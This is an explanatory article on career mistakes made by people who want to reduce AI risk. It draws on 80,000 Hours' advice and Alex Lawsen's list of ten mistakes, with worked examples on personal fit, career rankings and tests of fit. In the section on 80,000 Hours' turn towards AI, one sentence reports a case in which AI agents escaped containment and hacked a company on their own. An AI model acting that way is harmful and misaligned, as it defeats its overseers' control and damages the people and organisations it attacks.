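# Common career mistakes among people who want to reduce AI risk

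## How people choose careers to reduce AI risk, and where the list of mistakes comes from

Some people, including students picking a degree, software engineers, civil servants and nurses, choose their work to reduce AI risk, the chance that advanced artificial intelligence does catastrophic harm. People might lose control of it, someone might use it to make a weapon, or a small group might use it to take power and keep it. The field they want to join has "only a few thousand people", compared with millions who work on conventional social issues, according to 80,000 Hours' statement of strategy (2026).

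80,000 Hours is a nonprofit that gives free career advice to people who want their work to do a lot of good. Benjamin Todd and William MacAskill founded it in 2011 and named it after the rough number of hours in a working life. In a 2023 interview on one of the organisation's podcasts, Alex Lawsen, who managed its advisers, described ten mistakes that people who want to do good through their careers tend to make. Most of the mistakes apply to anyone with this goal, but several particularly affect people who worry about AI.

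### 80,000 Hours and its turn towards AI

80,000 Hours researches careers, ranks world problems and career paths, runs a job board, introduces candidates to employers and advises people one to one. Its audience is mainly English-speaking students and professionals aged about 18 to 45. According to its *Half-year update* for late 2025, it had 50 staff, and its four advisers planned roughly 300 calls for the following quarter. A survey of 91 organisations found around 181 placements through the job board. In September 2026, Addison, Luca and colleagues announced an AI adviser that anyone can use without applying (*AI Uplift for Careers (Free 80,000 Hours Career advising without an application)*).

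Four advisers making 300 calls a quarter between them would speak to about 1,200 people a year. In about three years, they would speak to as many people as now work in the whole field. Not all of these people will go into AI, but if many of them misunderstand the same advice, that could noticeably affect a field this small.

80,000 Hours has ranked AI as the top problem since 2016, though for years its staff also put a good deal of effort into other causes. In April 2025, staff announced in *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) that they would put their proactive effort into the transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms humans at most tasks. Two months later, in *Updates to our list of the world’s most pressing problems* (2025), they added AI-enabled power grabs near the top of the ranking. In July 2026 the organisation's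 job board stopped listing mid-career and senior posts in global health, animal welfare and climate change. It kept the junior ones, largely because people can build skills there and later bring them to AI. The board's manager reported in *Why we’re increasing the AI focus of our job board* (2026) that about 88% of users had clicked only or mostly on AI-related roles since the 2025 shift.

The same manager wrote of "an all-hands-on-deck situation" after AI progressed faster in 2026 than the manager had expected. By December 2026 companies are using AI to build better AI, and 80,000 Hours' *How to use your career to reduce risks from AI* warns that this loop could bring AGI with only a few months' notice. It also points readers to a recent case in which AI agents escaped containment and hacked a company on their own. A 20-year-old who reads this with two years of a degree left may well feel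 that there is no time to finish the degree.

### The jobs, and four terms

Technical researchers look for ways to keep AI systems from behaving dangerously. People in policy try to improve the decisions that governments and companies make about AI. Security specialists try to prevent breaches that could end in catastrophe. Operations staff handle hiring, budgets, logistics and other work that keeps organisations running. Others write or make videos for the public, and some recruit and train newcomers to the field. 80,000 Hours also recommends running for office and helping Chinese companies make their AI safe.

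Four terms come up constantly in advice about these jobs.

**Direct work** is a job whose own tasks should reduce AI risk. An office manager at a safety research institute does direct work, but a student taking a statistics course does not, even if they plan to use statistics there later.

**Career capital** is anything a person builds up that makes them more useful later. 80,000 Hours' *How to get good at something useful* divides it into skills, connections, credentials, character and "runway" (how long someone could live comfortably without an income). It gives the example of Kate, who went straight from university to a nonprofit and soon found she could advance no further. She went back to the corporate sector for several years, and thinks she would have done better to start there.

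**Personal fit** is how well a particular person would do in a role over time, compared with a typical person in it. Lawsen's example is someone who writes very good code very fast but believes that research close to philosophy is more valuable. That person might be an outstanding engineer but a middling theorist. Fit also includes liking the work, since someone who is good at a job but hates it may quit after a couple of years.

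**Timelines** are a person's probabilities for when AI will reach some stated level. Lawsen told 80,000 Hours that when people say they have "10-year timelines", they usually mean that ten years is the median. In one example he gave, the probability is 15% for the first three years, 35% for the next seven, 25% for the seven after that, and 25% spread thinly over the following century, so half of the probability falls after the first ten years.

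In January 2026, 80,000 Hours replaced the shorthand "AGI by 2030" in the announcement of its AGI strategy with "within the next decade". It explained in a note that its staff think AGI is more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030, though they don't put the chance of either above 50%.

### The ten mistakes

Lawsen went through the list with Luisa Rodriguez, a host of the podcast. In the order that 80,000 Hours gives, with a gloss on each, the mistakes are:

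1. Taking 80,000 Hours' rankings too seriously, as if the top career were the right one for everybody.
2. Not trying hard enough to fail, so that a test of a career can never give a clear "no".
3. Feeling obliged to have the most impact now, even at the cost of more impact later.
4. Feeling obliged to work directly on AI immediately.
5. Turning down a role on the ground that someone else would do it about as well.
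6. Constantly considering other options while in a good job.
7. Overthinking the choice of career, or trying too hard to optimise it.
8. Being unwilling to think things through for oneself.
9. Ignoring conventional career wisdom, such as the value of good grades.
10. Doing community work, such as running a student group, without being suited to it.

### What the list rests on

According to Lawsen, the list began when he noticed that certain things were "unusually common" in some people who resembled those his team advised. Once he had noticed a few, he began to see others. He offered no counts or comparison group.

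That is decent evidence that the patterns exist, because people explain their reasoning on an advising call, and an adviser who keeps hearing the same reasoning is unlikely to have imagined it. It is much weaker evidence of how common each pattern is, and little evidence of how much harm the patterns do. Suppose 40 of every 100 callers felt they had to work on AI at once. An adviser would naturally start to warn people about it. But if 40 of every 100 people who now do excellent work in the field had felt the same way at the same age, the feeling would predict nothing, and if 60 had, it would look like a good sign. Lawsen had only an impression of the first number and no figure to compare it with.

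The callers are also an unusual group. People who rushed into AI safety and did well have less reason to ask for career advice, so advisers probably hear more often from those for whom it went badly. Callers have also mostly read the organisation's advice already. Only people who have seen a ranking can take it too seriously, which is presumably why the episode's description jokes that it "isn't for" people who don't take the advice seriously enough.

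Rodriguez said that she had made seven of the ten mistakes herself, and that after six or seven years of work she had never held a job for more than twelve months. By then she was hosting the podcast. A person can evidently make most of these mistakes and still end up in a job that the organisation thinks valuable, but one career proves little, and she might have found a good job sooner without the mistakes.

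In Lawsen's favour, his first item criticises 80,000 Hours' own product, so he was not simply defending his employer. Several of the items can also be judged by their reasoning, however many people make the mistake. For example, the claim that a year of training is a waste because AI will arrive soon depends on when AI will arrive and how much the training helps, and anyone can estimate both.

### Going too far in a good direction

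Lawsen had doubts about the word "mistake" because he worried that people would hear it as blame, when in his experience the person was usually not at fault. Some had followed advice that did not suit them, and some, he said, might even need advice "in the opposite direction to most people". He considered calling the items "adjustments" to the advice people hear, but then said that most of them really were just mistakes.

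Near the end of the interview, Rodriguez asked for closing reflections, and Lawsen picked out one theme, "going too far in a good direction". A thoughtful person notices, often correctly, that conventional advice does not quite match what they care about, and then moves much too far away from it. For instance, convention favours prestigious, well-paid jobs. Someone who wants to do good sees correctly that prestige and pay are not the goal, but ends up ruling out every prestigious job, including one that would teach them what they need.

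Lawsen suggested that part of the problem is that English has no simple word for agreeing with the direction of a change but not its size. Suppose one person puts the chance of some event at 90% and a friend puts it at 75%. The friend can say "less likely than that" and explain why, but someone who hears only those reasons cannot tell whether the friend believes 75% or 10%. Similarly, "Career capital matters more than you think" is sensible advice for a student who wants to make a huge difference within months, but bad advice for someone who has already spent many years collecting credentials.

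The theme of good ideas taken too far does not cover the whole list. Not trying hard enough to fail looks more like ordinary fear of a bad result. Lawsen's example was that, as a teenager and at university, he prepared less for exams than his classmates so that a middling mark could never show what he was capable of. For the mistakes it does fit, the theme explains how sensible people arrive at a bad plan, but not how to judge how far to take an idea. Lawsen acknowledged this, saying he thinks people should push some things pretty hard.

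Whether a warning helps depends on the listener's situation. *How to get good at something useful*, a chapter of 80,000 Hours' 2026 career guide, warns against both failing to invest in oneself and waiting too long to have an impact. On its AI careers page, 80,000 Hours tells most readers to seriously consider dropping what they are doing to help with AI. It also advises most people early in their careers to spend one to three years gaining relevant skills before they focus on applying them, and says that not everyone should work on the problem. A frightened reader can come away with only the advice to drop what they are doing.

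### The anonymous answers of 2019

80,000 Hours published a similar list before Lawsen's. In April 2019, it published career advice from someone who did not want to be named, and the piece was received well enough that staff interviewed a larger group anonymously. One instalment, *Anonymous contributors answer*, collects their views on the mistakes people most often make when choosing work. Like Lawsen's list, it has ten headings. Staff chose contributors whose work they admired, and warned readers that some of the advice contradicted the organisation's own.

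Much of it covers points that Lawsen later made. Under "Assuming direct work is best", one contributor complained of all-or-nothing thinking in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and then do it. The contributor said that some people assumed direct work was automatically right, while others assumed their work was useless to the movement unless they had a job at one of its organisations. Another contributor thought it better to be world-class in some unimportant job than to be an "okay" AI safety researcher, because people at the top of a field get opportunities that others don't. A third thought it would be a big mistake for everyone to work on AI.

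The agreement is some evidence for the advice, since these contributors had already succeeded while many of Lawsen's callers were still looking. It is not fully independent evidence, because the same organisation picked the speakers and many of them shared its outlook. Some of the advice is also dated. The contributor who praised world-class skill estimated that it takes at least five years of hard work to develop, and often ten to twenty. At the time, most people at 80,000 Hours expected AGI much later than they do now, and someone who expects it within ten years would judge a twenty-year apprenticeship differently.

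The two lists disagree about how readily people should leave a job. An anonymous contributor advised people to start asking whether something else would fit them better as soon as they take a new job, and to be much more willing to leave, though perhaps only after six months so as not to waste the employer's training. Lawsen recommends almost the opposite, which is to choose, commit for a fixed period, and by default put off other offers until it ends. The contributor was worried about people who spend twenty or thirty years in work they dislike, while Lawsen was talking to Rodriguez, who had never stayed anywhere longer than a year.

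## Treating a ranking of careers as an instruction

The first item on Lawsen's list is about 80,000 Hours' own ranking of career paths. In 2023 technical AI safety research stood at the top of it, and Lawsen told 80,000 Hours that some people conclude from this that they have to become technical AI safety researchers. Spelled out, the reasoning is:

1. This path comes first in the ranking.
2. I should do as much good as I can.
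3. So I should take this path.

The conclusion follows only if everyone would perform equally well in every path, and 80,000 Hours, which made the ranking, doesn't believe that. It explains that it orders the paths by expected impact "holding personal fit for each fixed". This deliberately leaves out differences between readers, so each reader has to factor in their own fit.

Lawsen described an odd world in which people differ only in one general ability. The most able people fill the best job first, the next most able fill the second-best job, and so on. Even in that world, most people shouldn't aim for the top-ranked job, because it would be full before their turn came.

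### Multiplying the role by the fit

An older article, 80,000 Hours' *Personal fit*, has a formula that supplies the missing piece. With slightly different labels, it is:

expected contribution = value of the role for a typical person × personal fit

Fit can be measured as the person's long-term productivity in the job divided by the average productivity of the other people likely to take it. A typical person has a fit of 1.

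Suppose a typical person would contribute 10 in role A and 6 in role B. Someone with a fit of 0.5 for A and 1.5 for B would contribute 10 × 0.5 = 5 in A and 6 × 1.5 = 9 in B, so they should take B even though A ranks higher.

If A is instead worth 100, the same person would contribute 50 in A and still 9 in B, so they should take A, despite being half as good at it as a typical colleague. Their fit for B is three times their fit for A, so A is the better choice whenever it is worth more than three times as much as B, which means more than 18 in this example.

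So the fact that personal fit matters doesn't by itself settle whether someone should take the top-ranked path or do what they're good at. People on the two sides disagree about how much roles differ in value and how much one person's fit varies between roles.

The formula also assesses each person separately. *Personal fit*, an entry on the effective altruism discussion site EA Forum, adds that comparative advantage matters when people can coordinate. Suppose a research job and a policy job are each worth 10. Priya has a fit of 1.5 for research and 1.4 for policy, while Tom has 1.2 for research and 0.5 for policy. On her own numbers, Priya should choose research. But if she does and Tom takes the policy job, together they contribute 15 + 5 = 20. If they swap, they contribute 14 + 12 = 26. Strangers rarely know each other's numbers, though two friends applying for the same pair of jobs might.

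### How much people differ

Most of the evidence on fit comes from studies of how unequal people's output is. *How to find the right career for you*, a chapter of 80,000 Hours' 2026 career guide, quotes a study of leaders in a range of fields in which the top 10% of performers made about half of the contributions and the bottom 50% made about 15%. The average member of the top tenth therefore made about 17 times as many contributions as the average member of the bottom half.

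Performance differs much less between people in ordinary jobs. Daniel and Todd reviewed the research in *How much does performance differ between people?* and found that the top 1% in jobs such as cook or mail carrier produce 3 to 3.7% of the output. Among companies funded by the startup investor Y Combinator, the top 1% account for more than 80% of the total market value. Scientists with long careers fall in between, but closer to the cooks, with the top 1% writing about 4% of the papers and receiving about 7% of the citations.

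Psychologists disagree about how much to rely on such figures. O'Boyle and Aguinis (2012), in *The Best and the Rest*, studied 633,263 researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes in 198 samples, and challenged the assumption that individual performance follows a bell curve. A reply, *On the Distribution of Job Performance*, argues that the extreme skew they found may have come from the measures they used. It proposes seven criteria for a fair measure, including that it should reflect what people do and combine several behaviours.

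Commenters on *How much does performance differ between people*, the forum post that presented Daniel and Todd's review, made a related complaint. Book sales and citations come from markets where the winner takes most, so a slightly better author can sell vastly more books. One commenter pointed out that if a funder backs the second-best researcher instead of the best, the work is probably not much worse, even if the best gets a thousand more citations. For someone who wants to reduce AI risk, the quality of the work matters more than who gets the credit, and citations are a poor guide to quality.

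A theoretical argument also supports large differences. *The fair reward problem* (2019) traces it to the physicist William Shockley, who found gaps of up to a hundredfold between researchers in the same kind of laboratory. If a job consists of ten sub-tasks whose results multiply, a person who is 50% better at each will produce about 58 times as much (1.5¹⁰).

That arithmetic works only if the same person is better at all ten sub-tasks. If one researcher is 50% better at five of them and a colleague is 50% better at the other five, they tie. A forum commenter simulated the product of two abilities, each with the spread of IQ scores, and found that the top 1% of people produced only 1.6% of the total. With ten such independent abilities, the top 1% would produce about 3%, which is roughly what the studies found for cooks. Multiplying abilities produces star performers only if people differ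 a lot in each ability or the abilities tend to go together.

Differences in results also have to be predictable to help someone choose a career. Lottery results are very unequal, but every ticket is equally good before the draw. *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems* (2016) describes a scale from a "skill world" to a "luck world", measured by F, the share of the variation in success that remains among people of equal skill. F is close to 0 when skill explains nearly all the variation and close to 1 when luck does.

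According to 80,000 Hours, employers' best selection methods have a correlation of only about 0.4 with later job performance, though its older article gave 0.5 to 0.65. At 0.4, even the best single method leaves about 84% of the variation in performance unexplained (1 − 0.4²). That remainder is partly luck and partly skill that the method misses.

This makes a large difference to how much weight to give fit. Todd's summary of the research for 80,000 Hours, *How much do people differ in productivity?* (2021), suggests that in a field like scientific research, moving from the 80th percentile to the 90th or 95th could make someone's expected output several times higher. As a rough check, if output follows a log-normal curve (a bell curve in the logarithms) on which the top tenth produce half of everything, someone at the 95th percentile produces about 2.8 times as much as someone at the 80th.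 If we know only their percentiles on a test that correlates 0.4 with the logarithm of output, the expected gap shrinks to about 1.5 times.

A record of real work is probably better evidence than one test. Todd's summary reports that scores in the International Mathematical Olympiad predict later publications, and that scientists' early performance predicts their lifetime output even after allowing for luck. However, in a study cited in the 2026 guide, star investment analysts tended to drop in the industry rankings after another firm hired them away, so some of their apparent fit had depended on their old team.

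People can therefore justify in advance a difference in fit of perhaps 1.5 to 3 times in research-like work, and less in routine work. That is sometimes enough to overturn a ranking of 10 against 6, but far too small to overturn one of 100 against 6. Daniel and Todd finished their review "a little less confident" that predictable differences are often extreme, but they still think it is often reasonable to act as if the differences are large in expert work.

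There is no comparable data on the value of roles. 80,000 Hours calls the order of its list its own "take" and doesn't quantify the gaps between paths. It also warns that the best opportunities in a lower-ranked path will often be better than most opportunities in a higher-ranked one. Within a single path, 80,000 Hours' *AI safety technical research* similarly says that research leads probably have more impact than the people who carry out their projects, but that impact in any of these roles is "likely primarily determined by your personal fit".

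If jobs within a path vary that much, a difference of one or two places in the ranking means very little, and fit should usually decide between paths. Fit should usually not decide between a strong job on AI risk and a job with almost no effect on the problem, because even someone who does the second job twice as well will have little effect. The exceptions are people whose success brings them an audience or money that they then use to help with a problem. Isabelle Boemeke, a fashion model, used her social media following to promote nuclear energy, which experts had told her was necessary but unpopular.

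### "Technical or nothing"

Lawsen gave two cases of people who drop fit from the calculation, and they go wrong in different places.

Some people decide that it's "technical or nothing". Many of them would be terrible at technical work and correctly rule it out, but then conclude that they are no good at anything. Lawsen guessed that people associate general intelligence more strongly with mathematical ability than with other abilities that make someone great at a job. Policy and operations jobs are still available, but these people have stopped looking, or they take one and feel like failures.

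The other case is the fast programmer from Lawsen's example of personal fit, who reads that technical safety is best and then asks what is best within it. Someone tells them that nobody can make progress without working out the whole problem from first principles. So they try to become one of what Lawsen called the "philosopher kings", even though they looked promising because of their programming. They may spend years on this because they are clever enough not to fail quickly.

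Lawsen refused to say whether engineering or theory is more valuable on average. He argued that it was "vanishingly unlikely" that a person would be equally good at both, and that the difference would probably be large. The job market strengthens his point. According to 80,000 Hours, there are fewer roles in theory, particularly for people who are not research leads, whereas a strong software engineer could apply for some empirical safety roles straight away. Coding speed was rarer in 2023, when Lawsen imagined a programmer who wrote so fast that GPT-4 saved them no time. Someone choosing today should ask which of their engineering skills, such as judging whether an experiment is sound, are still uncommon despite AI tools.

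Lawsen added that technical AI safety already had plenty of people who were "pretty good" at maths and programming. He said it was short of people who were really great at the specific thing a role required. He expected some listeners to conclude that only geniuses should apply, which was one of the reactions he most wanted to argue against. Ability carries over between related subjects, so an amazing physicist would probably make a better theoretical chemist than the average person. But being great at a role also takes unusual interest in it, and people's interests differ.

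Simple arithmetic supports him. If ten roles need unrelated abilities, the chance that a given person is in the top tenth of the population for at least one of them is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If one general ability determined performance in all ten, the chance would be 10%. Abilities are partly correlated, so the real figure is somewhere in between, and even 30% would be far more people than there are geniuses.

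However, fit compares a person with others who are likely to take the job, and those people have often chosen it because they are good at it. Someone in the top tenth of the population for policy writing might be average among policy writers. Lawsen also based his claim about the shortage on what he had heard and seen by 2023, and the roles that are short of people now may be different.

### What a ranking leaves out

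In August 2024, within about a year of the interview, 80,000 Hours' *Updates to our research about AI risk and careers* (2024) swapped the top two places, putting AI governance and policy above technical safety research. Staff gave many reasons for the change. The number of governance jobs was growing particularly fast, and governments seemed readier to act than a few years earlier. Companies were pushing back against regulation, so sensible policy might need more advocates. Governance could also help with dangers besides misaligned AI, such as deliberate misuse, and even a technical breakthrough would probably need rules to make sure that companies used it.

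None of those reasons concerns whether a particular reader would be good at policy. Staff added that technical research would still "easily be many people's best option". A mathematician who started a PhD in 2023 because technical research ranked above policy had no reason to leave it in 2024 just because the two had swapped places. Specific evidence of being better at policy would already have been a reason to consider switching in 2023.

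The 2025 list had the same two paths at the top, followed by preventing engineered pandemics, information security, expertise in AI hardware, and work on making Chinese AI safe. In 2026, 80,000 Hours still lists governance first and technical research second on its AI careers page, then recruiting and training people for the field, but it doesn't describe the page as a ranking. In a 2026 career review carried by 80,000 Hours' *Narrations*, Aaron Gertler wrote that recruiting and training, or "fieldbuilding", "may actually have more impact" than the research and policy most people picture. In about three years, less time than many PhDs take, someone looking for an instruction could have found three different ones.

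A good ranking should show some of this movement. The 2024 swap was based partly on where an extra person would add most, given how many people were already there. If thousands of readers all treated the ranking as an instruction, the top path would become less neglected, an extra person would add less there, and the ranking would go out of date for that reason alone.

Which careers make the list also depends on what a small staff has had time to investigate. 80,000 Hours says its review of technical safety research, one of its two highest-ranked paths, rests on a "medium-depth investigation". It says there are surely many promising paths it hasn't written about, and it tells readers to take some of its older reviews "with a pinch of salt". People also tend to know most about the jobs nearest to them, so the rankers are more likely to mention a safety nonprofit whose staff they know than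 an obscure post in a national standards body. And a list for thousands of readers is unlikely to include a job that only one or two people could do.

Even when a topic is removed from a list, the people who made the list may think it is as important as before. When 80,000 Hours rebuilt its ranking of world problems in June 2025 to suit its new focus on AI, it removed some topics but kept their articles online because staff still thought the topics were very important.

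### Starting from aptitudes

The EA Forum's entry *Career choice* credits Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, with distinguishing four ways to choose a career. A person can start from a path (a particular role on a particular problem), an aptitude (something they could become good at and use in many roles), a cause, or a rule of thumb such as "do work you can be great at". 80,000 Hours mostly works with paths, while Karnofsky mostly recommends starting from aptitudes, although he advises people to consider several of the four.

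Suppose a civil servant writes unusually clear briefings. An adviser who starts from career paths would see governance and technical research at the top of the ranking and ask how well she would do in each. An adviser who starts from her aptitudes would ask how she could become excellent at explaining complicated subjects, which she could do in a ministry, a newspaper or a law firm. She would look only later for the place where that skill does most to reduce AI risk, which might be policy work or communications at a research group.

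Karnofsky's method is to look for fit first and role value second. This is an advantage when role values keep changing. For example, her writing would have been useful both before and after governance and technical research swapped places in the ranking. It is a disadvantage when roles differ enormously in value, as in the example of 100 against 6. Someone who only asks what they could be great at may never consider role A, where they would have done far more good despite being mediocre at it.

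The two methods are more similar than they seem. 80,000 Hours advises people early in their careers to consider picking a broad set of skills before settling on one path, and it advises people who already have several high-impact ideas to choose between them mainly by fit. The ranking is then used to suggest options, which seems about right. Aptitudes are probably the better starting point for a 20-year-old with little idea of what jobs will exist, while paths are probably better for an experienced lawyer who can move into AI policy this year.

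### Five friends and one podcast

People can also misuse a ranking by letting it replace their own judgement. Lawsen described people who notice that their intuitions disagree with the advice, assume that clever people must already have settled the question, and squash the intuition because they think it shows they are "bad or stupid". But they may know something that the rankers didn't. Someone who has worked in a parliament may have good reason to think that a recommended kind of policy job has no influence there. If she assumes she must be wrong, any error in the ranking is likely to go unnoticed.

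Friends can make this worse by seeming to confirm the advice. Lawsen pointed out in the interview that if a listener and their friends have all heard the same podcast, the listener may hear one idea five times and treat it as five independent pieces of evidence.

An example shows the size of the error. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that policy is the right path for them, and each friend is twice as likely to recommend policy if it is the right path as if it isn't. Five independent recommendations multiply the odds by 2⁵, to 32 to 1, or about 97%. If all five friends are repeating one podcast, the odds are only 2 to 1, or about 67%.

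The friends will usually have done some thinking of their own. When the errors in n opinions correlate at r, averaging them is as good as averaging n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent opinions. Averaging five friends' opinions with a correlation of 0.8 is therefore as good as averaging about 1.2 independent ones. The career guide's advice to average at least five people's predictions of one's chances in a field works much better with five managers who have each hired for a different organisation.

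The people who make the rankings face the same problem. One reason 80,000 Hours gave for ranking governance first in 2024 was that many people with technical track records were choosing to work in it. Some of those people may well have been following 80,000 Hours' advice already. If so, the organisation was counting some of its own influence as independent evidence, and there is no way to tell how much.

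Lawsen thought that refusing to listen to anyone and reasoning from first principles was "maybe an even bigger mistake" than deferring too much, and he said nobody needs to solve all of moral philosophy before taking a job. A person with a few free weekends can't interview dozens of employers, follow several governments' plans and read the research on misuse. Someone who tries will probably end up with a less accurate ranking, and will have less time to find out what they are good at.

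A sensible compromise is to defer to the rankers more on the value of roles, because they have seen much more of them, and less on fit, because they have never met the reader. Friends can help more with fit. If five friends listen to the same podcast, their views on whether policy matters more than engineering count as roughly one opinion, but each may separately remember how the reader behaved when a project went wrong.

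### A way to use a ranking

Here is one procedure, using the programmer who is tempted by theory:

1. List about five options. Take some from the ranking, but include at least one job that no ranker has written about.
2. Give the top-ranked option a role value of 10 and score the others against it. The ranking is a reasonable starting point, adjusted for anything known about the actual job and employer. The programmer gives theory 10 and safety engineering 7.
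3. Write down fit as a range, and keep it close to 1 unless there is strong evidence, such as a record of similar work or an offer from people who hire for it. The programmer writes 0.4 to 0.9 for theory and 1 to 2 for engineering.
4. Multiply. Theory comes to between 4 and 9, and engineering to between 7 and 14. The ranges overlap, so a short trial of theory could still change the answer, but engineering is ahead.
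5. Ask how much better the top-ranked option would have to be. Taking the middle of each range, the programmer's fit for engineering is about 2.3 times their fit for theory, so theory would have to be worth more than about 16 to win. If they believe that it is, they should be able to say why.
6. Ask everyone who gave advice where they got their view, and count each original source once.
7. Write the date and the main reason next to each role value. If the reason was "governments are hiring", check that they still are before starting a two-year degree in public policy.

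## Weak tests of personal fit and constant reconsideration

The programmer choosing between theory and engineering needs a trial of theoretical work, because their estimates for the two overlap. The trial will help only if it could lead them to give up theory. Many people set up trials that can't lead them to give up the option they're testing, which Lawsen calls not trying hard enough to fail. Others find a good job but keep comparing it with the alternatives, and some compare alternatives for so long that they never start anything.

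### Tests that cannot fail

Speaking to 80,000 Hours, Lawsen described a would-be writer who fills a folder with drafts and posts one every six months, not under their own name. After two years, this person may still have no idea how good their writing is.

Lawsen also gives the example of someone who studies a new field for an hour and a half a week. Over six months, that is 39 hours, or about one working week. Nobody knows how much a person should learn at that pace, so the student can always believe it's going well. Lawsen doesn't object to a few hours of reading at the start, which shows whether someone wants to read more. But once they know they do, another six months of the same doesn't help them decide whether to change careers.

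Rodriguez gave an example from her own career. After a work trial at 80,000 Hours didn't lead to a job, the colleague who had worked with her on it told her to try really hard to excel at research somewhere else, because finding out that she couldn't would be valuable too. She got a research job at Rethink Priorities, where she hid early drafts so that nobody would notice if the research was bad, and put off publishing to avoid critical comments. Lawsen replied that a capable person who works very hard and shows nobody the early stages will reliably produce something at least fine. So nobody was going to tell her to try something else, such as podcasting.

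A new researcher would learn little about her fit by polishing a report in private for months, as some made-up numbers illustrate. Suppose she thinks there is a 30% chance that she is excellent at the work. The polished report will turn out acceptable 95% of the time if she is excellent and 90% if she isn't, so an acceptable report should raise her estimate only to 31%. Now suppose she instead writes a draft in a weekend and shows it to experienced researchers, who would call it unusually promising 60% of the time if she is excellent and 15% if she isn't. Praise should raise her estimate to 63%, and a lukewarm response should lower it to 17%.

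The weekend draft is also much more frightening. If someone avoids real tests because they have nothing to fall back on, Lawsen would address the lack of a fallback first. When Rodriguez tried out as a podcast host, she knew she could probably edit episodes or help prepare interviews if it went badly, and she had warned her partner that she might fail.

### Setting up a test

Lawsen suggests that people testing a career option check whether they can describe a situation in which they would conclude that it isn't working. He also recommends looking for an option they do very well at and enjoy, rather than one that is just fine. People early in their careers usually have several options that might suit them very well, and if they settle for the first one that goes acceptably, they may never try the one they would have been great at.

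He has sometimes suggested that people set aside a weekend or a couple of days to try the new work intensively, instead of reading a little each week. One exercise he liked was to summarise part of biosecurity in ten hours, five on each day of a weekend, and then send the summary to people who could tell whether it was nonsense. The forum post *List of short term less than 15 hours biosecurity projects* sets similar limits, recommending about five hours of reading, feedback before the project reaches fifteen hours, and fifteen minutes at the end to write down what was good and bad about the process.

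The test should also resemble the job. *How to make career decisions and have impact* points out that tests for a career in biology are very different from tests for journalism, and that general advice rarely includes enough examples. Someone considering AI policy could read a draft law and write a two-page briefing on it by a deadline. Someone considering safety engineering could try to reproduce a published experiment in a week. If people in the job use AI tools, people testing their fit should use them too, and then judge the part they did themselves. An AI model can now write a passable summary of a field in minutes, so such a summary shows much less about its author than it did in 2023.

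The programmer might write down this plan before starting: "I'll spend ten hours this weekend on a critique of one published argument about AI safety. I'll send it to three people who do this kind of work and ask how it compares with early work by people they've hired. If none of them would encourage me to continue, or if I'd hate a month of days like these, I'll drop theory and apply for engineering jobs."

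### False negatives

People who would do well in a career can fail a poor test of their fit for it. Rodriguez gave the example of someone who struggles to stay motivated on an independent research project and concludes that they can't do research. In a real job they would have a manager, and the problem might disappear. Lawsen imagined someone who gives up on the career because their brain feels tired ninety minutes into their first long timed exercise. He would rather they finished the weekend and then looked back at all of it. People who almost never feel that they are doing well should also rely more on feedback from colleagues and managers than on that feeling.

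In the numerical example, an excellent researcher would get a lukewarm response 40% of the time, so one such response lowers the estimate to 17%, not to zero. A second failure, on an independent test, would lower it to about 9%. But if she worked alone both times, and working alone was the problem, the second failure would barely change the estimate. She would learn more from working on someone else's project for a month. Job applications are another kind of test, but their results are noisy.

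### What a test is worth

A rough formula for the value of a test, measured in years of work on the current path, is:

value of a test = chance that it changes your path × yearly gain if it does × years left − cost

Suppose a three-month trial has a 20% chance of moving someone to a path where they would achieve 50% more each year, and that they have ten years left in which their work will matter. The expected gain is 20% × 0.5 × 10 = 1 year of work. The trial takes 0.25 of a year, so they come out 0.75 of a year ahead. If they have only two years left, the expected gain is 0.2 of a year, which is less than the time the trial takes, so they shouldn't do it. The break-even point is two and a half years.

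A ten-hour test takes about 0.006 of a working year. Suppose it is much less informative than the three-month trial and has only a 5% chance of changing the person's path. With two years left, the expected gain is 5% × 0.5 × 2 = 0.05 of a year, about nine times as long as the test takes. With ten years left, the expected gain is 0.25 of a year, which is large for ten hours but much less than the three-month trial would bring. On these numbers, the three-month trial is the better choice only if the person has more than about 3.3 years left.

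Someone can also start with a weekend test and commit to three months only if it goes well. The 80,000 Hours career guide recommends a similar series of steps: two to five hours of reading about a field, two to twenty hours of talking to people in it, a project of one to four weeks, and only then an internship or graduate study lasting between two months and two years. It advises people to stop when their answers no longer change or they have used up the time they set aside. A person with short timelines should usually stop at an earlier step.

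Three refinements matter in practice:

- Few people know how many years they have left, but they can use an average. Someone who thinks that two years and ten years are equally likely should use six, which makes the three-month trial worth 0.6 of a year before its cost.
- Some changes of path will be mistakes. If a quarter of them lose 0.5 a year instead of gaining it, the average gain falls to 0.25 and the trial is worth half as much.
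- A trial may teach useful skills or produce useful work, which lowers its real cost.

By the same formula, a test wastes time and effort if someone would carry on whatever happened, because the chance of a change is zero. They would do better to skip the test and start the job.

### Switching, searching and never starting

Rodriguez's short jobs tended to end the same way. After nine to twelve months, someone would suggest a role that sounded important, and she would compare it with her own work, which she assumed couldn't be very valuable because she was the one doing it. She knew most people would advise against leaving so soon. But she was trying to have as much impact as possible, so she felt refusing to consider the new role would mean choosing her own comfort.

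People are usually less effective when they start a new job. Suppose a person works at half their full effectiveness for the first six months in any job. Someone who moves every year averages 75%, while someone who stays for three years averages 92%. The mover's jobs would have to be about 22% more valuable on average to make up the difference. This leaves out the skill people keep building after six months. The anonymous contributor to 80,000 Hours who praised world-class skill had in mind 30 to 80 good hours a week for 45 to 50 weeks a year. Even at the low end, five years of that comes to 6,750 hours. Someone who changes field every year would complete about a fifth of that in each field, although some skills would carry over.

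Lawsen told 80,000 Hours that he also often speaks to people who stay in their jobs but get little benefit from staying. He thinks their jobs are excellent, but they feel terrible about them and spend time and energy applying for others in case something better exists. Other people try to avoid this misery by making sure they have found the best option before they start. But desk research soon stops helping, and they can answer some questions, such as whether they would like the work, only by doing it. They may also be waiting to feel "reasonably sure", which is a sensible standard for most career decisions. But people who try to prevent catastrophes may never reach it, because they rarely get clear feedback on whether their work helps.

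Lawsen recommends the same remedy for all of these people:

1. Decide in advance how much information to gather, and gather it.
2. Choose the option that looks best.
3. Do it for a fixed period.
4. Review the choice at the end of the period, and not before.

He compared this to rowing alone. Someone who faces backwards, pulls hard and stops every minute to check the map will beat someone who faces forwards and pushes the oars to watch the course. He thought a couple of years was the right period for people at about his and Rodriguez's stage. A newcomer might spend a day thinking, a week trying something, and another three weeks on it if it is going well.

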